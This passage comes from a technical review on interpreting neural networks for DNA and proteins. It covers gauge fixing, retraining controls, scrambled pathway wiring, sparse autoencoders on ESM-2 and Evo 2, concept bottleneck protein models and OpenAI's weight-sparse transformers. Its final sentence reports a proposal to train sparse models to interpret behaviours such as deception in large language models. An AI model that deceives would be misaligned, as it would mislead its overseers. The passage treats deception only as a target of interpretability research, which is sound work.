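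The method can also correct a database label. One motif family seemed to belong to NRF1, but its influence correlated better with the expression of BANP, a TF recently found to recognise a similar motif. But the method rarely narrows a family to a single TF. In the kidney data, 55 of 132 TFs correlated strongly with their motif family's influence, an average of more than three for each of the 16 families. The method also assumes that a TF's activity depends on how strongly cells express its gene, but cells can activate a protein they have already made.

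### Different parameters, same predictions

Even if the motif and the protein are both right, the number attached to them may be partly arbitrary, because different sets of parameters can produce identical predictions.

The invented ExplaiNN model from earlier had a FOX-like unit with an output of 2.0. Doubling the output and halving the unit's weights gives:

| Version | Unit output | Weight for FOXA1 | Contribution to FOXA1 | Weight for CTCF | Contribution to CTCF |
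|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Rescaled | 4.0 | 0.75 | 3.0 | −0.1 | −0.4 |

ExplaiNN can make this change exactly, because each unit ends in a ReLU, and doubling the input to a ReLU doubles its output. No data could show which version is right. Comparing the FOX unit's weight of 1.5 with the GATA-like unit's 0.6 therefore cannot show that FOX matters more for FOXA1. One can still compare a single unit's weights for different outputs, since rescaling changes them all by the same factor. Rescaling does not change the contributions, which is a good reason to report them instead of the weights.

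The second example uses the GATA matrix, whose entries for A, C, G and T in the first position were −2.0, −2.0, 1.7 and −2.0. Adding 2 to all four gives 0, 0, 3.7 and 0. If we also subtract 2 from the model's constant term, every sequence keeps the same score, because each has exactly one base in that position. GATA still scores 3.7 + 1.7 + 1.3 + 1.0 − 2.0 = 5.7. But A, C and T appear to count against binding in the original column, whereas in the new one they appear neutral and G appears to count for more.

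A PWM calculated from counts doesn't have this ambiguity because each entry is defined as the logarithm of a ratio, whereas the entries of a matrix learned in training have no such definition.

Physicists call a change of this kind a gauge freedom. In *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships*, Posfai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) count the gauge freedoms in common models. An additive model has one for each position. A DNA model that also has a term for every pair of bases at every pair of positions has seven more for each pair of positions. For a sequence four bases long, such a model has 113 parameters and 46 gauge freedoms.

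With pair terms, the ambiguity can make interactions appear where there are none. An A in the first position always occurs with one of the four bases in the second. One can therefore subtract 1 from the A's own entry and add 1 to each of the four pair terms that combine it with A, C, G or T in the second position without changing any prediction. If all the pair terms were zero before, the model now appears to contain four interactions. *Symmetry, gauge freedoms, and the interpretability of sequence-function relationships* warns that in Potts models of proteins, the terms for pairs of amino acids likewise cannot be read as interaction strengths without further constraints.

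### Fixing the gauge

The remedy is to add a rule that selects one set of parameters from all the equivalent ones, which is called fixing the gauge. Posfai and colleagues describe three common rules for additive models. In the zero-sum gauge, the entries at each position add up to zero. In the wild-type gauge, the entries for a chosen reference sequence are zero, and in the maximum gauge, the best base at each position has an entry of zero. The table applies these rules to the third position of the GATA matrix, with the weaker site GACA as the reference:

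| Base | Original | Zero-sum | Wild-type (GACA) | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | −0.6 | 0 | −2.3 |
| C | −1.0 | −0.6 | 0 | −2.3 |
| G | −1.0 | −0.6 | 0 | −2.3 |
| T | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Added to the constant | 0 | −0.4 | −1.0 | 1.3 |

All four columns give the same predictions, and T is always 2.3 above C. The right choice depends on the question. With the zero-sum gauge, the constant is the average score of all possible sequences, and each entry is a difference from that average. The wild-type gauge suits mutation experiments, because each entry is the effect of one mutation in the reference sequence. The maximum gauge shows how much each base lowers the score compared with the best one.

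For models with interactions, Posfai and colleagues recommend hierarchical gauges, which include the zero-sum and wild-type gauges. These assign as much of the variation as possible to single bases, so a pair term contains only what the two bases do beyond their separate effects, and the four false interactions above would disappear.

Some models have too many parameters for the direct method, which multiplies the parameters by a matrix whose size grows with the square of their number. This becomes impractical above about 10,000 parameters, but a model with interactions of every order for sequences of nine bases has 5⁹ = 1,953,125, although only 262,144 such sequences exist. Martí-Gómez, McCandlish and Kinney (2026), in *Gaugefixer*, present software that works through the sequence one position at a time and handles millions of parameters in seconds. They used it on a model of the Shine–Dalgarno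 sequence with nearly two million parameters and found that ribosomes prefer very similar sequences at different distances from the start of the gene, with small differences.

Many networks are trained with a penalty on the squares of their weights. Like gauge fixing, this penalty selects one set of parameters from those that make the same predictions. But Posfai and colleagues point out that the penalty also changes the predictions, which gauge fixing does not.

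Their formulas cover models with explicit terms for bases and combinations of bases, but not the scale of ExplaiNN's units. Designers would need another convention to set that scale, such as giving every unit the same average output. No convention can determine how much each of two nearly identical units contributes for a motif they both detect. If both detect FOX sites, a contribution of 3.0 could come entirely from one or equally from both, and the split may depend on the random initial weights.

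### Retraining from another random start

Training the same network several times shows how much the results depend on the starting weights. Hepkema and colleagues trained scover ten times on the kidney data, which gave 6,000 filters, and discarded motifs that appeared in fewer than half of the runs. Only 13.3% of the filters belonged to the 16 reproducible families of known motifs. On data from 20 mouse tissues, 717 of the 6,000 filters fell into 13 families, 11 of which had also appeared in the kidney. The set of motif families is therefore fairly stable, although most individual filters don't belong to any of them.

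Researchers have studied this problem more closely in networks wired according to biological pathways. These networks read data about genes, such as which ones are mutated in a tumour, rather than sequences, so the findings apply to sequence models only by analogy. Each hidden unit stands for a gene or a pathway, and two units are connected only if a database records a relationship between them. P-NET, a prominent example, has units for 9,229 genes and 3,073 pathways. It uses data from 1,013 patients to predict whether a prostate cancer has spread.

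Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, retrained P-NET 50 times with different random starts. Its accuracy hardly varied, and many units kept similar importance scores, but in two layers the unit ranked first in the published network ranked second. DTox, a network that predicts whether chemicals are toxic, was much less stable. Correlations between the importance scores from pairs of training runs ranged from 0.98 to −0.98, so some pairs gave almost opposite interpretations.

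Stable scores can be misleading too. Esser-Skala and Fortelny shuffled the patients' diagnoses so that P-NET had nothing real to learn. The importance scores were still reproducible across random starts, and they correlated at 0.48 with the scores from the real data. In another control, they made every input a perfect predictor of the diagnosis, and some units still consistently scored higher than others. A unit can get a high score simply because many paths through the network lead to it.

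To correct for this, they subtracted the shuffled-data scores from the real ones. The androgen receptor, which has a well-established role in prostate cancer, kept a high score. TP53, a gene involved in many processes, fell below zero. The correction also made the results more specific to each type of cancer. Correlations between the scores for four types fell from 0.55–0.83 to −0.02–0.47.

tiSFM's coefficients for Pax5 and Ebf1 were stable across ten runs, but the P-NET result shows that stability alone does not prove that a label is right. Hepkema and colleagues did run a control of this kind on scover, by mixing up which group of cells each measurement came from. The variance explained fell from 15% to 6% for the kidney, but only from 28% to 14% for the mouse tissues. Half of what scover explained in the mouse data was apparently common to many cell types, so a motif with a high score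 in neurons may not be specific to neurons.

### Scrambled wiring

A more direct test of labelled structure is to scramble it and see whether predictions get worse. Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025) did this for 15 pathway networks in *Sparsity is All You Need*. They replaced each network's connections with the same number of random ones and trained each version 20 times. The random networks predicted significantly better in three cases, and the other 12 showed no significant difference.

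The random versions also identified many known disease genes. In DeepKEGG, a cancer network, 21 of the 100 most important features were known to be related to tumours when the network used real pathways, compared with 20 when it used random ones. Caranzano and colleagues conclude that such networks may benefit mainly from having few connections, which limits overfitting when there are few patients. If so, a unit named after a pathway predicts well for reasons unrelated to that pathway.

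Other networks have done better on this test. In *Graph Structured Neural Networks for Perturbation Biology*, a network with the true biological connections performed 24% better on average than one with random connections, though even the random version beat several other kinds of network. In *HINN prioritizes multi-omics biomarkers associated with cognitive decline*, shuffling the connections increased the squared error for most outcomes, but some of the altered networks had slightly lower absolute error than the original.

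In *Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning*, Nordenstorm, Baghdassarian and colleagues (2026) added 100 false connections to a model of signalling inside cells. Training weakened the false connections more than the real ones if the penalty on large weights was strong enough. They consider this test necessary but not sufficient for trusting a model.

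The equivalent control for tiSFM would be to shuffle the columns of each of its 862 PWMs, keep the names, and retrain with the filters frozen, because training could otherwise turn a scrambled motif into a useful one. Nobody seems to have published this control. Balcı and colleagues found that tiSFM predicted well with frozen motifs. If it predicted equally well with scrambled ones, its coefficients would be weak evidence about the proteins they are named after.

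### Simulations with a known answer

Simulated data come with a complete list of the correct motifs and rules, which real data lack. The *seqgra* software (Krismer, Hammelman and Gifford, 2022) generates sequences from rules the user chooses, such as "class 1 has these two motifs 10 bases apart", and records which positions follow from a rule and which are background. The network trains on only the sequences and their classes. After training, the software checks whether the attribution scores fall on the positions that follow from a rule.

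Krismer and colleagues used this to compare versions of a small network. With enough data, every version predicted almost perfectly, so accuracy alone could not distinguish them. Versions with batch normalization, which rescales values between layers, needed up to 100,000 more examples to reach that accuracy. The version that relied most on the right positions used dropout, which switches off random units during training.

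Chen and Capra simulated more realistic enhancers. They defined 12 arrangements of motifs: five clusters that each repeat one motif, five clusters of different motifs, and two enhanceosomes with fixed spacing and orientation. Each of the 12 classes of enhancer combined two arrangements. For the negative examples, they moved the motifs around so that a network could not succeed just by recognising single motifs. A deep network separated the classes almost perfectly, with an AU-ROC of 0.999.

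Chen and Capra examined what the network had learned by computing gradients for each unit in its second-to-last layer and grouping binding sites that affected the same units. This assigned 85.1% of sites to the correct arrangement. One unit responded to two different arrangements, so any single label for it would have been wrong. The researchers also used knowledge that nobody has with real data when they set the clustering method to find 12 groups and named each group after the true arrangement of most of its members. The method failed to recover the arrangements when the negative examples were unsuitable or when too many binding sites belonged to no arrangement.

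Simulations can also show when to ignore an interpretation. In *Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance*, Miller, Roman and colleagues (2025) changed how often one gene was mutated in half of their simulated patients. Whenever P-NET predicted better than chance, it ranked that gene first. But the gene also rose in the rankings when it was mutated often and there was no real difference between the two groups, so importance scores from a network that predicts poorly are not worth interpreting.

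### Ranking the tests

The table ranks the available tests from weakest to strongest by how much a pass says about a label:

| Test | What a pass shows | Labelled designs that have passed |
|---|---|---|
| Database match | The part resembles a known motif | Many filters in most designs; tiSFM and SAM start from known motifs |
| Simulated data | The design can recover rules like the simulated ones | ARGMINN; ExplaiNN for single motifs but not for arrangements |
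| Module swap | The part is useful to a network that did not train with it | SAM, partly |
| Independent assay | The part predicts a measurement of what it is named after | BoltzNet; the protein models fitted with MAVE-NN and MoCHI; SAM, mostly in exons |
| New mutations | Changing the pattern in cells has the predicted effect | The random-exon splicing model |

The module swap ranks below independent assays because a part could pass it and still have the wrong protein's name.

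The order of the last two rows is debatable, because they test different parts of what the label claims. An assay of CTCF binding can show that a filter finds CTCF's sites, but not that those sites affect the outcome. Mutating the sites can test their effect, though it doesn't identify the protein that binds them. The best experiments do both. Avsec and colleagues edited motifs with CRISPR and then measured binding, although they were testing a rule extracted from BPNet rather than a labelled part.

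ExplaiNN and tiSFM have had little testing of either kind. The main support for their labels is that the important motifs belong to TFs with known roles in the cells concerned. This is encouraging, but researchers notice familiar names more easily than wrong ones. ExplaiNN's filters have somewhat better support. Novakovsky and colleagues trained ExplaiNN separately on four kinds of data for the TF GATA3, three of them from test-tube experiments, and got very similar motifs each time. The test-tube experiments used purified protein with no neighbouring TFs, so these motifs probably describe GATA3. But the name in these models came from the experiment, and naming a filter trained on accessibility data is harder.

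ARGMINN's attention scores did less well against footprints of bound proteins than on simulated data.

The strongest tests are the most expensive, so they cover few labels. Nagai and colleagues note that experiments with dense mutations are still feasible only at one place in the genome or a small set of places. Experiments with new mutations have tested two of the random-exon model's 20 features, and independent assays cover 18 of SAM's 79 proteins and five of BoltzNet's 124 transcription factors.

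## What can be built in when the parts are not known in advance?

Most of the labels tested so far came from lists that biologists had compiled before anyone trained a network. The list of TF motifs is long, but *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* reports only about 350 curated motifs in the Eukaryotic Linear Motif database, which covers short functional patterns in proteins. Whole-genome annotations mark genes, exons and some other elements, but they have gaps. Nobody has a comparable list for networks that write text or computer code.

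Among the DNA models, tiSFM needs a list of the parts in advance, while ExplaiNN and ARGMINN need only their general form, a short pattern that can occur anywhere in the sequence. In a text model even the form is unknown, since an idea such as sarcasm has no fixed length or spelling.

Researchers have tried three approaches when they have no list of parts to build in. They search a trained network for parts, label properties they can already measure, or impose a general structure and work out afterwards what the parts are.

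### Searching a trained network

Researchers train protein language models by hiding some of the amino acids in natural proteins and having the network predict them. Genome language models learn in a similar way from DNA. No output corresponds to a named protein or function, so the outputs don't provide names for the network's internal parts.

Single neurons are hard to name too, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to undo this. *SAE-RNA* (2025), which applies the method to an RNA language model, gives a compact version:

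f = ReLU(W_e x + b)

x̂ = W_d f + c

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

Here x is the list of neuron values at one position in the sequence, f is a much longer list of feature values, and x̂ is an approximation of x computed from f. The first term of the loss penalises errors in x̂, and the second keeps most features at zero.

Take an invented layer with two neurons and an autoencoder with three features. The table shows what one unit of each feature adds to each neuron:

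| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zinc finger | 1 | 0 |
| Membrane segment | 0 | 1 |
| Kinase site | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Neuron values of 1.2 and 1.6 could represent a zinc finger at 1.2 plus a membrane segment at 1.6, or a kinase site at 2. Both reproduce the values exactly, but the penalty is 2.8λ for the pair and 2λ for the kinase site, so training favours the kinase site. Neuron 1 alone could not distinguish a zinc finger from a kinase site, because it is active for both.

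Some autoencoders fix the number of active features instead of penalising the sum of their values. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* describes one that keeps only the largest values across a whole batch of positions, so a complicated position can use more features than a simple one.

### What autoencoders found in proteins

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) applied autoencoders to a small version of the protein model ESM-2, expanding the 320 neurons in each layer to 10,240 features. They compared both the neurons and the features with 433 kinds of annotation in Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database. At most 46 neurons in a layer matched an annotation, and those covered 15 kinds. Up to 2,548 features matched, covering up to 143 kinds.

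They also ran the kind of control that tiSFM lacks. When they shuffled the weights of ESM-2 and trained new autoencoders on the shuffled model, no feature matched any of the biological concepts, although hundreds still tracked individual amino acid types. The matches to biological concepts therefore depend on what ESM-2 learned.

However, a feature can be matched to a domain and named after it while detecting only a small part of it. For example, one feature responds to two positions in the tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of amino acids long. The feature covers only 1.1% of the amino acids labelled as part of this domain, but Simon and Zou counted a domain as found if the feature responded anywhere inside it, and by that count it found 100% of them. This is a sensible way to credit a feature that detects something specific.

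Simon and Zou could label fewer than 20% of the features using Swiss-Prot. For the rest, they had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a description of each feature from example proteins. Claude then used the descriptions to predict how strongly other proteins would activate the features, and the median correlation with the true values was 0.72 across 1,200 features. But Claude also had database information about those proteins, and it predicted only the highest activation in each one. A description could score well by naming the right protein family and still be wrong about what the feature detects in those proteins.

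*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) scales this up, applying an autoencoder with 16,384 features to a protein model with 6 billion parameters. Exactly 64 features are active at each amino acid. GPT-5 described every feature, assigning 3,096 to structural motifs, 2,984 to ligand-binding sites and only 269 to sequence motifs, but having a description for every feature doesn't show that the descriptions are correct. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* reports that working out what a feature means physically still relies heavily on manual analysis by experts.

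Some evidence comes from outside the databases. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compared labelled features with laboratory measurements of mutated proteins, which the autoencoders had not used in training. Proteins lost more function when a mutation silenced a labelled feature at more positions. The unmatched features may also be useful. In *InterPLM*, all but one of the proteins on which a certain feature was highly active were labelled as having a Nudix box, a short motif. Another database confirmed that the remaining protein should have had the label too. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, treat predictive features with no known function as hypotheses about unknown mechanisms. *Position* (2025) recommends autoencoders in general as tools for discovering unknown concepts.

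Simon and Zou also tested whether features affect ESM-2's output. Collagen has a glycine at every third position, and three features respond to this repeat. Raising the activation of any of the three at one glycine made the model more likely to predict another glycine three positions later. Features that only detect glycine had no such effect at a distance. Simon and Zou chose this pattern because it is easy to measure, and steering more complex properties remains difficult.

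### What autoencoders found in genomes

Evo 2 is a genome language model trained on 9 trillion bases of DNA from all domains of life. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports internal features associated with exon–intron boundaries, transcription factor binding sites, elements of protein structure, and prophages, which are viral genomes inserted into bacterial DNA. According to Goodfire, steering Evo 2 through its features is considerably harder than steering a text model.

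Another group has tested the prophage feature. Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026), in *LAMBDA*, ran it on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. In some genomes it was active in the prophages and quiet elsewhere. In others it was noisy, or active in the wrong places. They scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for guessing:

| Method | Score |
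|---|---|
| Evo 2, prophage feature | 0.636 |
| Evo 2, classifier trained on labelled examples | 0.680 |
| geNomad, the best conventional tool | about 0.79 |

That is a good result for a single feature that nobody trained to find prophages. It also shows that a feature's name, when based on clear examples, can be accurate in one genome but not in another. Some of the apparent errors may be real prophages, since the published annotations seem to have missed at least a few.

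Regulatory DNA is probably the hardest place to use this method, because an autoencoder cannot recover a motif that the underlying model never represented. Nagai and colleagues explain that evolution preserves what a regulatory element does more than its exact bases, so many different sequences can do the same job. A model trained to predict bases mostly learns the background, and its representations of human regulatory regions are often less informative than those of models trained on binding or accessibility.

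Lists of known parts are also used to check the features a model learns. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) evaluates its features by comparing them with binding sites from JASPAR. *Genome-Factory* (2025), a software library that includes autoencoders for genome models, describes them as an initial step and not yet a validated tool for biological discovery.

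### Split and merged features

Nagai and colleagues object that a single autoencoder feature often captures part of a concept or merges several, and that researchers mostly interpret these features from indirect evidence such as overlap with annotations.

The penalty can cause features to merge. Suppose that zinc fingers and membrane segments in the invented layer always occurred together, each with a value of 1. Two separate features would incur a penalty of 2λ. One merged feature that adds 0.71 to each neuron per unit of strength could rebuild the same values at a strength of 1.41, with a penalty of only 1.41λ. The autoencoder would then represent the network's two parts as a single feature.

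*InterPLM* reports examples of splitting. Three features respond to slightly different spots in the binding site of kinases. Three others match the annotation for a barrel-shaped structure in one family of receptors. One of these is almost perfectly specific to that family, with an F1 score of 0.998. The other two, with scores of 0.793 and 0.611, respond to many kinds of barrels, so the database label is too narrow for them.

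Splitting a concept across several features, as with ExplaiNN's nine CTCF units, makes it hard to measure how much the concept matters, although a biologist might welcome a separate feature for each part of a binding site.

### Attaching labels to what people can measure

The designers of a concept bottleneck model name its concepts before training. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) describes protein language models with up to 3 billion parameters and 718 labelled concepts. Some concepts are annotations, such as the organism a protein comes from or the process it takes part in. Others are physical properties that software can calculate from the sequence, such as electric charge.

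The model first condenses the partly hidden protein into one summary vector. From this it predicts a value ĉᵢ for each concept, and multiplies that value by a trainable vector eᵢ. A separate branch produces an unlabelled vector u for each hidden position. One linear layer combines the two:

zᵢ = ĉᵢ · eᵢ

probabilities of the amino acids = softmax(W · [z, u])

Loss = L_prediction + α · L_concept + β · L_orthogonality

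The concept loss is the squared difference between the predicted and true concept values, excluding any that are missing. It trains each unit to match the concept it is named after. The orthogonality loss pushes the labelled and unlabelled vectors to be perpendicular.

Because the last layer is linear, each concept contributes separately to the score of each amino acid, as each unit does in ExplaiNN. A simplified, invented example has one concept, charge on a scale from 0 to 1, and two candidate amino acids. The weight is 3 for lysine, which is positively charged, and −3 for glutamate, which is negatively charged.

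| | Lysine | Glutamate |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of charge, predicted at 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Contribution of the unlabelled part | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Probability | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Contribution of charge after someone sets it to 0.9 | 2.7 | −2.7 |
| New probability | 0.99 | 0.01 |

In the trained model, acidic amino acids have negative weights for charge, basic ones have positive weights, and the three large aromatic ones have high weights for aromaticity. This confirms that the labels work as intended, but it isn't a biological discovery, because a protein's amino acids define these properties. Faults can also show up in the weights. When Ismail and colleagues deliberately scaled the aromaticity values badly, the weights for aromaticity came out close to zero, and changing that concept no longer affected the output.

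Researchers tested steering on 14 properties by hiding 5% of each protein, changing one concept and letting the model fill in the hidden part. The property moved in the intended direction nearly every time, and on average three times as far as in models that receive the concepts as extra input. When they steered two properties at once, both moved in the intended direction in 94% of cases, compared with about 25% expected by chance.

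Part of this success came from using attribution scores to choose which amino acids to hide. This doubled the effect compared with choosing at random. One of the two rival models had its positions chosen at random, but the other also used attribution and still did worse. Ismail and colleagues also redesigned siltuximab, an approved antibody, to make it less water-repellent. Their model came second to LaMBO-2, a method trained specifically for that goal. The team ran all of these tests on computers and scored success by formula.

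Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about hidden amino acids, from 1 for a perfect model up to 33 here. The scores for 10,000 antibodies suggest that the labels cost little:

| Model | 24 million parameters | 150 million | 650 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | 4.29 | 3.20 | 2.48 | 2.50 |
| LBSTER, no concepts | 8.20 | 2.97 | – | – |
| ESM-2, no concepts | – | 4.84 | 3.41 | 3.01 |
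| Concepts as input | 4.57 | 2.62 | – | – |

The bottleneck model beat ESM-2 at every shared size, but at 150 million parameters it did worse than LBSTER and the model with concepts as input. Differences in training could explain gaps this size in either direction.

### What the unlabelled part carries

The small loss in performance is less surprising given the unlabelled vector, which can hold anything the 718 concepts leave out. Ismail and colleagues consider this vector unavoidable, because no fixed list contains everything needed to generate a protein, and the model would predict unacceptably badly without it. They acknowledge that some concept information can remain in the vector and that the model might then not use the labelled units.

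In SAM, leakage meant that a labelled part carried extra information. Here, information that a label describes can also be encoded outside the labelled part. In the invented example, suppose the unlabelled part contributed 6 to glutamate instead of 2, because it also encoded that the protein should be negatively charged. Setting the charge to 0.9 would then raise the probability of lysine to only 0.60.

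The orthogonality loss discourages the model from storing the same information in both the labelled and unlabelled parts, but doesn't rule it out. If the labelled part stored a charge c as (c, 0) and the unlabelled part stored it as (0, c), the two vectors would be at right angles for every protein. The loss would then be satisfied even though the charge could be read from either vector.

Two related methods add labels to existing models. *PLM-eXplain* divides the internal values of a trained protein model into a part made of hand-crafted features and a compressed remainder. *ProtSAE* (2025) uses annotations while training an autoencoder, so that chosen features correspond to known concepts from the start. Both methods are also limited to concepts that somebody has already annotated. *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* presents ARGMINN as a way around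 this limit because it learns its concepts, which are motifs, from data. However, most properties of a protein have no template comparable to a motif filter.

### Removing most of the connections

A designer who knows neither the parts nor their form can still discourage a network from spreading a concept over many units. Anthropic's softmax linear unit (2022), an activation function for language models, was an early attempt. Its softmax makes the units in a layer compete, so fewer are strongly active at once. This made more neurons readable, but it may also have hidden other features.

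In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI restricted the weights instead. They trained small language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few incoming and outgoing connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept across many neurons.

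To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit, meaning the fewest neurons and other units that could do the task when the rest were frozen at their average values. At the same overall prediction error, circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary dense ones. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

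The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later in the string, an attention layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the type of closing mark.

A second circuit decides whether a list of lists needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. With an invented threshold of 0.15, it would work like this:

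| Text so far | Open brackets | Length | Average | Brackets predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues correctly predicted from the circuit that long lists would cause the model to make a mistake. Nobody had seen this mistake before, so the prediction strongly supports their account of the circuit. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

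They studied only three circuits in this detail, chosen because they seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The units in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, so the circuit would be hard to find without already knowing the task. On more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also had other functions.

### The price of sparse weights

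In a model of fixed total size, keeping fewer nonzero weights made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Enlarging the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both. But Gao and colleagues have not scaled past tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of equal ability. They expect sparse models will probably never match the most capable models.

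They therefore also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two together, along with translators that convert between their internal values. Each translator works like an autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's units. When they changed the sparse model's "quote type" unit and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a string with the other kind of quotation mark. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect, and they call these results preliminary.

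*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests whether single weights have their own meanings in a sparse model of computer code, a matched pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, and the dense model Pythia-70m. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models passed the paper's checks, far more than in the dense models.

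### Which lessons need a list

Several findings from DNA models hold even without a list of parts. As in Koo and Eddy's pooling experiments, the sparse and dense language models predicted equally well but differed greatly in how easy they were to interpret. Models that could less easily spread a concept over many units were easier to interpret. The problem of unlabelled side routes also recurs in SAM's Aggregator and in the unlabelled vector of the protein models.

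Freezing filters at known values and checking a learned part against a database both require a list of known parts. A "quote type" unit has no database entry or purified protein to compare it with, so researchers have to rely on interventions and on predictions about new inputs. Without a list, they also cannot count the parts they have missed. Games offer a partial replacement. Simon and Zou point to studies of models trained on chess and Othello, where the state of the board provides labels for the features.

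*A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* argues that legible networks remain difficult to build for very general problems but are feasible for a narrow task, because the designer can restrict what the network computes. For large language models, Gao and colleagues similarly suggest training a sparse counterpart on one important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusal, and leaving the rest unexplained.
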